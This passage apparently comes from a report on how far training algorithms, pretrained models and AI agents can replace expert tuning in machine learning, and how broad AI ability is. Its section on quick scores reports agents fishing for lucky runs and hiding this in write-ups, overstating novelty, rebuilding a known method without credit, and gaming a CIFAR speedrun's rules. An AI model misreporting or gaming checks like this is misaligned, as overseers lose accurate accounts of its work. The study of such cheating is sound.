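*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes a later self-tuning round with 13 entries and nine tasks, including language modelling. Each entry used the same settings on every task, except for the batch size. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first but reached only six of the nine targets, missing language modelling and both image-recognition tasks. The same algorithm written in a different software framework came fifth and reached a different set of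 targets. Lion came eleventh, and no entry used a learned optimiser.

The runner-up was nominally AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW. Its developers had set that average to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted at most about 113,000, so it was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. A version that really used the slow average came twelfth, but it often missed targets narrowly and would have come second if every target had been 10% easier.

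The organisers also measured how much training slows when every task uses the same settings. They ran four optimisers on all nine tasks, with 100 combinations of settings for each optimiser. They scored each run by dividing the time limit by the time the run took, or was on course to take, to reach the target.

| Optimiser | Best single combination for all tasks | Best combination for each task | Share kept |
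|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW (a variant of AdamW) | 0.989 | 1.509 | 65.5% |
| DiLoCo | 0.786 | 1.279 | 61.4% |
| Muon | 0.927 | 1.973 | 47.0% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.583 | 1.403 | 41.5% |

Muon was the fastest optimizer when tuned separately, but it lost more than half of its score without separate tuning. The learning rate was among the two most important settings in almost every case. For NAdamW, the best learning rates for two speech-recognition networks hardly overlapped, even though both trained on the same recordings.

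DiLoCo, which combines AdamW with a second optimiser that acts at intervals, looked the easiest to tune. Only 1% of its hyperparameter combinations did very badly, compared with 70% for NAdamW. But the researchers searched a roughly threefold range of learning rates for DiLoCo and a 500-fold range for NAdamW, so their choice of ranges may explain much of this difference.

### TabPFN: pretraining instead of tuning

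TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables, avoids tuning in a different way. A hospital, for example, might use a table with one row per patient to predict which new patients will develop a disease. For about twenty years, the best tools for this were gradient-boosted decision trees, such as XGBoost and CatBoost, which add many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. These tools usually benefit from tuning on each new table.

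*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a transformer trained on about 100 million artificial tables. A program made each table by generating a random network of causes and effects, passing random numbers through it, and recording some of the results as columns. The program then hid part of one column, and the transformer learned to fill in the missing values from the rest of the table. Pretraining took two weeks on eight consumer GPUs.

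The hospital gives TabPFN the whole table, including the rows without an answer, and the network predicts all the missing answers in one pass. This is in-context learning, so the hospital has no learning rate to set. The developers have already done the difficult work, including deciding what the artificial tables used for training should look like.

Hollmann and colleagues, some of whom work at Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, tested the model on 29 classification datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. It took 2.8 seconds on average and scored 0.939, while CatBoost scored 0.822 after up to four hours of tuning. These scores exaggerate the difference because the researchers rescaled the results on each dataset so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0. If accuracies ranged from 90% to 92%, a method with 91.5% would score 0.75. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation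 Models* (2026) reports unscaled averages of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 datasets.

TabPFN was also slow at single predictions. With 10,000 rows and 10 columns, it took 0.2 seconds to predict one new row, about a thousand times as long as CatBoost. Tuning still helped a little, raising TabPFN's score to 0.952.

The size limits have since grown quickly. The table gives the largest sizes for which the developers report strong results or recommend the model.

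| Version | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 1,000 | 100 |
| *Nature* version, January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5, November 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3, May 2026 | 1,000,000, or 100,000 | 200, or 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5, September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

The limit for version 2.5 comes from later company reports. The original report, *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), described strong results only up to 50,000 rows.

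### Tests against tuned methods

*Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) independently tested TabPFN 2.5 on twelve medical tasks. TabPFN beat the best of twelve standard models on two tasks and lost on ten, mostly by less than 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the median case, it took 5.5 times as long as the best standard model. The comparison was slightly unfair to TabPFN because the researchers picked the best standard model for each task after seeing the results, and some tables had more rows than version 2.5 was built for. Of the 21 earlier medical studies the paper lists, seven favoured TabPFN, seven favoured standard methods and seven had mixed results.

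TabPFN-3 did better in finance. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that it beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting whether borrowers default and 6 of 7 for predicting how much lenders lose. Results on medical data were again mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost on small diabetes and heart-disease datasets but lost to it on two large sets of intensive-care records, scoring 0.792 to XGBoost's 0.819 on one and 0.759 to 0.792 on the other.

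The evidence conflicts most for large tables. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that one pass of its model beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours on 13 datasets with up to a million rows. But the company assembled that benchmark and limited it to 200 columns. *Beyond IID* (2026) used 142 datasets and compared pretrained models with tuned neural networks as well as trees. The pretrained models were competitive up to 100,000 rows, but TabPFN-3 fell far behind on the 22 larger datasets. Several Prior Labs employees co-wrote *Beyond IID*, which makes the unfavourable result more convincing.

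The pretrained models also did worse when the test rows came from a group missing from the training table, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports first place overall on the same benchmark, but tuned neural networks still did better on large tables, new groups and predictions about later periods. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, however, the new version matched the best tuned methods for new groups and later periods.

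## How much of the expert's work can AI agents do?

An automatic search can only try the settings and ranges that people give it, but an AI agent can rewrite the training program, start a run, read the error messages and decide what to try next, as a human expert does. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computer cluster. In tests during 2026, agents were competitive at choosing numerical settings and useful for keeping experiments running. The evidence is mixed on how well they judge which experiment to do next, and they have rarely invented a training method that worked.

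### Choosing the numbers

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a small program called autoresearch, which gives an agent a file of training code and a score to improve. The agent changes the code, trains a small language model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the score improves. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a run of about two days in which the agent tried about 700 changes. Around 20 worked, and together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy said he had missed these changes when he tuned the code by hand.

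An ordinary search might have done just as well in two days. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared four classical searches, four methods that relied on a language model, and one hybrid. The researchers gave each method 24 hours of training time and repeated everything with three random seeds. A script picked 14 settings out of Karpathy's code, including four learning rates, the weight decay, the batch size and the number of layers, but the researchers chose the ranges by hand. The code-editing agent could change anything in the file.

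The score was bits per byte, the number of binary digits the trained model would need to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Karpathy's starting settings scored about 0.991.

| Method | Language model | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |
| Hybrid | Qwen, 0.8 billion parameters | 0.9766 |
| TPE | None | 0.9768 |
| Agent that edits the code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
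| CMA-ES | None | 0.9785 |
| Agent that edits the code | Qwen, 27 billion parameters | 0.9814 |
| Random search | None | 0.9873 |
| Agent limited to the 14 settings | Qwen, 27 billion parameters | 0.9904 |

The scores of TPE and the code-editing agent with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 differ by 0.0002. This is a tie, because each method's scores typically varied about ten times as much between seeds. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, which might well do better.

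The agent limited to the 14 settings did worse than random search because it hardly left the starting point. Its average step from one trial to the next was about a twenty-fourth as long as random search's. Two other methods based on language models had the opposite problem and proposed networks too big for the GPU's memory in 48% and 61% of their trials, although the models had access to a record of which earlier proposals had failed. Random search failed this way in 56% of trials and TPE in only 11%. The language models had a lot of general knowledge about training networks but were poor at keeping track of their own trials' results.

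CMA-ES has the opposite strengths, so Ferreira and colleagues combined the two. In the hybrid, CMA-ES proposes every trial. On 30% of trials, a language model is given the proposal, the current state of the search, the five best results and the last 20 trials, and can replace the proposal with its own, which it nearly always did. With Opus 4.6, the hybrid had the best average score of any method, and its lead over TPE was larger than the usual variation between seeds. The evidence is still limited, because the test used only three seeds and one small model.

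Agents can also choose a network's components. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) let two agents run 10,469 experiments over 27 days on recognising collisions in dashcam videos. The choice of components explained 94% of the variation in scores, and Li concludes that the agents were doing genuine architecture search. But people had listed the components the agents could choose from, and much of the effect came from one of them, a network pretrained on video. The 100 best experiments all used this network, but it was one of only six options for that part of the system, and random search's best results used it too.

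After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search. But the paper also gives 0.9245 as the best score of the whole project, which is inconsistent with these figures, so the comparison may be unreliable.

### Running and repairing experiments

A simple program can restart a training run after a loss spike, but it can also get stuck in a loop, as the K2 team's did. An agent can read the logs and code to look for the cause.

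The broadest figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), which estimates how often agents inside the company completed research tasks on their own. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

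The gap between monitoring and launching is large for two tasks that sound similar. This may be partly because a single mistake in the data, code, settings or chips spoils a launch, while a monitoring agent mostly has to notice that something has gone wrong. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's figures for broader kinds of work between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

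These are a company's estimates about its own products, and they cover only the tasks that its researchers chose to hand over. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (Infobae, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. They may have learned which tasks agents are good at. Better agents could also lead people to delegate harder work, which would have the opposite effect. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. OpenAI's researchers still value the agents highly. When they were asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

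Li's dashcam project provides a small independent measure of repair work. When an experiment crashed, for example because it ran out of memory, a language model read the error and proposed a change to the code. It made 64 attempts, and 52 worked the first time. Repairs also mattered to the results. Fixing four bugs in the surrounding software produced most of the improvement in the project's best score, and the search itself contributed less.

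In July 2026, OpenAI also announced that an agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, had helped post-train a real model, the smaller Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Post-training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining, so it includes many of the sensitive settings described earlier. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 81-page document on the models' capabilities and safety does not mention Sol's contribution. Sol's help could have been choosing the settings or merely starting the runs.

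Agents seldom set the direction of the work. OpenAI sorted its agents' activity by phase of research in September and found that high-level planning was still rare, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

### Judging what to try next

A researcher with good judgement picks better experiments, and so needs fewer of them and less computation. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses this link to measure judgement separately from programming skill. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a second agent, the same for every model tested, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The tested model then decides what to do next. It can use one GPU for up to 40 hours within 120 hours of real time.

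The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data, training language models and fine-tuning them. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret to stop future models from learning the answers. They recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or NVIDIA. At least two of them attempted each task under the same conditions as the models, without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt became the standard for that task.

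The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 GPU-hours to reach a certain score and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, which is equivalent to needing about 17 GPU-hours where the expert needed 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differed greatly between tasks. The comparison favored the experts in one way, because it used the best human attempt but the models' average over six attempts. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while one by an expert cost $9,123, including pay.

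Opus 5.5's advantage was mostly in speed. The models' compute multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts', ignoring the computation used, have doubled only about every 15 months and show no acceleration.

The models also did too little to check whether an improvement was due to chance, which matters in a field where random seeds can change results so much. The strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

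TasteVal's tasks come with a clear score and quick feedback, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore hid the scoring method and the validation data in four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts had not tried the harder version, which would presumably have slowed them down too.

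A researcher also has to decide which problems are worth working on, which TasteVal doesn't test. Anthropic built a test that comes closer to measuring this skill, called TASTE, from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the test's preferred answers about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60% at its highest effort and 48% at low effort, which is no better than guessing. Agreement with experts is a weaker standard than results, because the experts may be wrong about which experiment would have worked.

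Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent without a ready-made score. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. One of the papers concerned TabPFN, the pretrained model for tables. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's main research question, six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and further credits for GPUs to produce its own paper. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

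The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had started well, with research directions close to those the original researchers had taken. But they tested these ideas on small artificial or hand-assembled datasets, got negative results, and treated those results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never made a fundamental change to their approach afterwards.

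The instructions also told the two agents to send drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and their papers exceeded the length limit.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and people who have spent months on one approach may undervalue another. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in a companion essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study. They recruited collaborators with other views, and some of these disagreed about why the agents failed. Some thought the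 agents lacked creativity, and others thought they had become fixed on an early conclusion and could not use feedback.

The software around the model could also have caused the failures, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold for it. They saw nearly all the same failures.

### Inventing methods

Tuning starts from methods that somebody has already invented. Muon, μP and DreamerV3's reward scaling each changed which settings mattered or how engineers could find them, so an agent that could invent such methods could do much more than tune.

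*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to match a recent human invention. The invention was SDPO, a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had finished training too early to have seen it. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

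Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods. But the technique made training much slower, and some of the gain came from changes outside the scope of the task. Counting only the gain within scope and comparing runs of similar length lowers the figure to 15%.

Models released later had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and they did better but did not fully match its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, which it did not mention in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild SDPO and gave up after several poor results. Fable 5 did not match the original result even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

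The test covered one invention and had no human comparison group. Published methods are also the successes among many attempts, most of them unpublished, so an average researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched SDPO either.

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent four hours on one GPU to improve the code for each of ten training methods, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and pruning (removing weights from a finished model). The researchers then ran the new code from the start for up to 12 hours and measured the result with a test the agent had never had access to. They scored the results on a scale where the original method gets 0.1 and a perfect result gets 1.

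The average score was 0.166. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, which is about a sixth of the way from the original method to a perfect result. Perfection is usually out of reach, so a low score is not as bad as it looks. A clearer sign of weakness is that 124 of the 290 attempts made the method worse.

Just over half of the attempts that changed anything (141 of 263) left the learning procedure as it was and adjusted things such as hyperparameters, the length of training and how often to save the model. Their average score was 0.126, barely above the original. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example by altering its loss or its data, and averaged 0.226. When the researchers let the agents reason for longer, the share of attempts that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score doubled. Longer reasoning probably also made the work more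 careful, so these changes may not explain all of the improvement.

Jaffe and Sherburn saw the same pattern. They sorted 540 of the models' TasteVal submissions by originality, using a language model with web access to look for earlier work. Most of the stronger submissions combined known techniques, a few altered one, and none contained a component that was new to the field. Of the human experts' submissions, 20% tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined known techniques and 8% altered one. None of these contained a new component either, so people evidently don't invent much when given a set task and 40 GPU-hours.

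Agents have had more success proposing training methods where good tests already exist. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), agents designed training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery, without harming general ability. The best methods reduced the behaviour significantly, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had not used.

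AI agents may be starting to contribute research ideas at OpenAI. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The post-training researchers credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

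### Why a quick, reliable score helps so much

In Karpathy's run, about 97% of the agent's changes didn't help. This hardly mattered, because each failure took only five minutes and was immediately clear from the score. An agent can make up for mediocre judgement by trying hundreds of things, as long as there is a reliable external check on which ones worked. Developers who can afford only one full run, like Kakao's, cannot work this way. Nor does the method work for judging whether a paper has answered its research question, because no program can check that.

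Training methods probably add to this advantage. Reinforcement learning for language models works best on problems whose answers a program can check, so models get much more practice at improving a checkable result than at deciding what would count as a checkable result.

But an agent that is good at raising a score will also raise it in ways that nobody wanted. In Epoch's test, both models kept repeating almost identical training runs and reported the best ones. Suppose a new method has no effect, and random seeds typically shift a run's score by 1 point. On average, the best of five runs that differ only in their seeds will then score about 1.2 points above the true level, and the best of 20 about 1.9 points. Fable 5 described its repeats in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its repeats in its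 write-up. Both write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were.

Other tests have had the same problem. In one public contest, the goal is to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 dataset as fast as possible on a single GPU. An agent could get round the intention of the rules by, for example, doing some of the work before the clock starts. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes Claude Fable 5 as the leader in both speed and this kind of gaming. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

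Careful design can reduce cheating. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the final test data, wrote their instructions to discourage cheating, and had another agent review every run. They found no cheating in the final submissions of the current leading models. In earlier models' invalid submissions, the most common violation was training on the validation data. But these checks take work, and an engineer who has to repeat an agent's experiments to verify the results saves less time than one would expect from the agent's success rate.

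On TasteVal, Claude Opus 4.8 had a compute multiplier of 0.84, statistically indistinguishable from the experts' 1, but it also wrote the two papers that the reviewers rejected. TasteVal supplied the problem and the measure of success, and the model had to reach a better number with few experiments. For the papers, it had to decide what evidence would answer the question and whether it had enough, and it concluded much too early that it did. A model can therefore be good at improving a given score but bad at judging what evidence it needs. Epoch's test also supplied a score, but matching SDPO required the kind of new idea that neither the models nor the human experts had produced on TasteVal.

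How much agents speed up the whole job depends on the parts they cannot yet do. If agents did half of a project a hundred times faster and people did the other half at the usual pace, the project would still take 50.5% of the original time. Kapoor and Narayanan expect quick progress where success is easy to check, such as making existing systems more efficient, and much slower progress elsewhere.

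## Does broad training remove the limit to narrow tasks?

The models behind these research agents also translate letters, explain tax forms and write songs. In 2015, each of those jobs would have needed its own network. Broad training has removed most of the limit to narrow tasks, but models are still much worse at some tasks than at others that look no harder, and they do not keep learning a job after release.

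### Why earlier networks were narrow

A typical image classifier from around 2015 has a last layer of 1,000 neurons, one for each category in its dataset, and its training loss compares their outputs with the correct label. A user cannot ask it how many dogs are in a picture, because it has no input for the question and no output for the answer. Even adding one category requires another neuron and more training.

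Engineers could reuse part of such a network. They kept the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, replaced the last layer and trained the result on a new dataset. This greatly reduced the data needed, but it produced another narrow system, with one dataset, one output format and one objective.

### One format for many tasks

Language models avoid the fixed output layer because text can express almost any task, and the user chooses the task by writing the input. To continue "The French word for cheese is", a model has to translate, and to continue "17 + 25 =", it has to add. Pretraining on a large share of the internet therefore includes a little practice at a huge number of tasks, all by predicting the next token.

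In 2020, GPT-3 showed that broad training could let one model do many tasks, though unevenly. Given a few worked examples in the input, the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, almost always added two-digit numbers correctly and got about 80% of three-digit sums right, but fewer than 10% of five-digit sums. It did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

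DeepMind's Gato extended the idea beyond text in 2022. DeepMind's engineers turned images, button presses and robot-arm movements into tokens, and trained one network with about 1.2 billion parameters on 604 tasks. With the same weights, Gato could play Atari games, caption photographs and stack blocks. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks. But it learned them mostly by copying demonstrations of those same tasks, so its breadth came largely from the number of tasks it was trained on.

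Current models are far broader. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines, and also finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. It also said that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. GPT-6 Cyber and Gemini Robotics 2.5 are, as their names suggest, versions for particular fields, so developers still specialise some models.

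### When training on one task helps or harms another

Training a network on one task can reduce its error on another, which is called transfer. A network with two weights can show this. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 0. In task A, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the right answer is 2. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 3. Training on B alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 0. The output for A rises from 0 to 3, so its error falls from 2 to 1.

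If the network has already learned A, with both weights at 1, training on B still raises w₁ to 3. This changes the output for A from the correct 2 to 4, an effect called interference. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but training on B alone cannot reach them because B's second input is 0, so w₂ never changes. Training on a mixture of A and B does produce these weights.

The two tasks affect each other because their inputs overlap. In a large network, the effect depends on how much the activations produced by the tasks overlap, which is much harder to predict. Since 2025, several groups have measured the effect in language models by training them with reinforcement learning on one subject and testing them on others.

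Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters separately on 3,000 problems from each of six subjects. Scores in maths, code and science rose readily with training on other subjects, but scores on logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables improved substantially only with training on the same subject. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a smaller Qwen model, whose maths scores improved with training on any of four subjects but whose logic and puzzle scores hardly changed with training on anything else.

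Other results conflict with these and with each other. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on maths improved puzzle-solving but often made coding worse. In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025), training on either maths or code improved both. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates the minimum accuracy that theory can guarantee. Training on maths raised this guaranteed minimum in all three other subjects, by as much as 25.9 points, while training on database queries lowered it in maths by about 4 points.

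The starting model probably explains part of the disagreement, judging by the results of Cheng, Huang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. These are some of the two models' scores, in per cent, before and after training.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
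| Programming contests | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following exact instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Questions about a passage, asked in conversation | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

Qwen got better at planning and worse at using tools, and Gemma did the opposite.

Some of these changes reflect how the models present their answers more than their ability. Qwen began as a raw pretrained model with no training in answering users, so its jump from 11.8 to 53.6 in the last row may come largely from learning to finish with a clear answer. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, a raw model trained on code started writing in a rigid format from which the scoring program could not extract answers, and its scores fell on most other subjects. A version that had already learned to follow instructions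 mostly improved.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also looked at how Qwen reached its answers. They collected 16 attempts at each of 240 questions, before and after maths training, and used a language model to sort them by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, Qwen used three strategies before the training and binary search all 16 times afterwards.

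This suggests that reinforcement learning makes the strategies that work in maths more common in other tasks too. The model would then do better on a task where those strategies work, and worse on one that needs a strategy that has become rare. It would not have to learn anything new for this to happen. In 12.7% of its attempts, the trained model did follow a strategy absent from all 16 of the raw model's attempts at the same question, but 16 attempts are too few to tell a new strategy from a rare one.

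The same shift can narrow the range of problems a model can solve even as its usual score rises. With one attempt per problem, maths training raised Qwen's average on AIME 2024 from 15.7% to 33.5% (the sampling settings differed slightly from those in the table). With 1,024 attempts, the raw model solved 90% of the 30 problems at least once and the trained one 83%, a difference of two problems. But on BoxNet puzzles, which the raw model rarely solved, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

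### Jagged ability

In the summer of 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, according to The Indian Express, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, and they told him to walk.

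Andrej Karpathy calls this pattern "jagged intelligence". Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, traces the image of a jagged frontier to a study co-written by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI in the workplace. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI help in that experiment substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks but made it worse on others that looked similar. Toner gives the example of a model that ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost, and it told one customer it would be waiting by the shop in a blue blazer and a red tie.

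Average scores hide this unevenness. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of ten kinds of task has the same average as one that is always right on nine kinds and always wrong on the tenth. The second would be more useful than the first if people knew which kind of task not to give it, but they often find out only after it has failed.

One proposed cause is that developers train models mainly on tasks with checkable answers. The report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a test described below, argues that reasoning models can automate work where the base model has enough knowledge and answers can be checked exactly. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tests part of this by separately varying the training questions and the source of the reward. The reward came either from a program that checks answers or from a reward model, a second network trained to score answers.

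Training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved maths and code nearly as much as training on maths with a checker. Open-ended answers improved much only with the reward model; with a checker, the gains levelled off whatever the questions were. So open-ended work does seem to improve less when models practise on checkable problems, but developers can train on open-ended work directly. However, a reward model passes on the preferences and biases of its own training data. The experiments covered only single replies without extended reasoning.

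Thin pretraining data is another possible cause. Cheng, Hao and colleagues explain their results by arguing that maths, code and science are common in pretraining data, so reinforcement learning on almost anything brings out ability that is already there, while logic puzzles and tables are rarer and the model has to learn them. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* fits this account, since the problems that benefited most from reinforcement learning were ones the base model already solved fairly often. But neither group varied the pretraining data. Showing that thin data is the cause would require pretraining otherwise identical models with different amounts of material on one subject. Logic puzzles may also just need strategies that maths problems don't.

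The Indian Express also points to a lack of physical experience, because the internet contains comparatively little about what happens in the physical world. Driving is the clearest case. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares the 50 supervised hours a learner in Florida needs with the more than 200 million miles Waymo's driving system has covered on roads, plus billions in simulation. The comparison understates the learner's experience a little, since it leaves out some 16 years of moving around and watching traffic, but the gap is still enormous.

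The repair-shop mistake is weak evidence for this cause, because almost everything written about car repairs implies that the car has to be at the shop. More likely, the question resembled thousands of others about whether a short trip is worth driving, and the chatbots answered it the same way. AI can also do some physical work, as the Mercedes-Benz result shows, though sorting parts on a production line is much more controlled than driving through a city.

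Large models are hard to diagnose because nobody knows which intermediate steps they use. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes a small network trained on a task with a known intermediate step. The network had to predict a property of the next board in a series. This required a sum computed from the current board and information from earlier boards. The network learned the sum well for some boards and badly for others, which explained part of the unevenness in its predictions. A large model might likewise fail at a task that looks simple because the task depends on a step the model has only partly learned, but this experiment is far too small to show that.

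### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

A list of a system's skills, however long, does not show how well the system would handle a task that isn't on it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet therefore proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the new situations are from the old ones. He did not present this as the only valid definition. If one chess player reaches a certain level after 200 games and another reaches it after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently.

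He built a test to go with it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must apply the same rule to a new grid. The rules involve only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and counting, and every task is different. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, also uses grids, but its tasks require several steps of reasoning. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about five minutes to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task.

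ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The score depends on how many actions this takes:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)².

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who finished the level. A model that takes twice as many actions scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the score for beating the human figure is capped.

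The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, describes every game as solvable by people. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered a game for the test if at least two finished it, so an average person would not necessarily score 100%.

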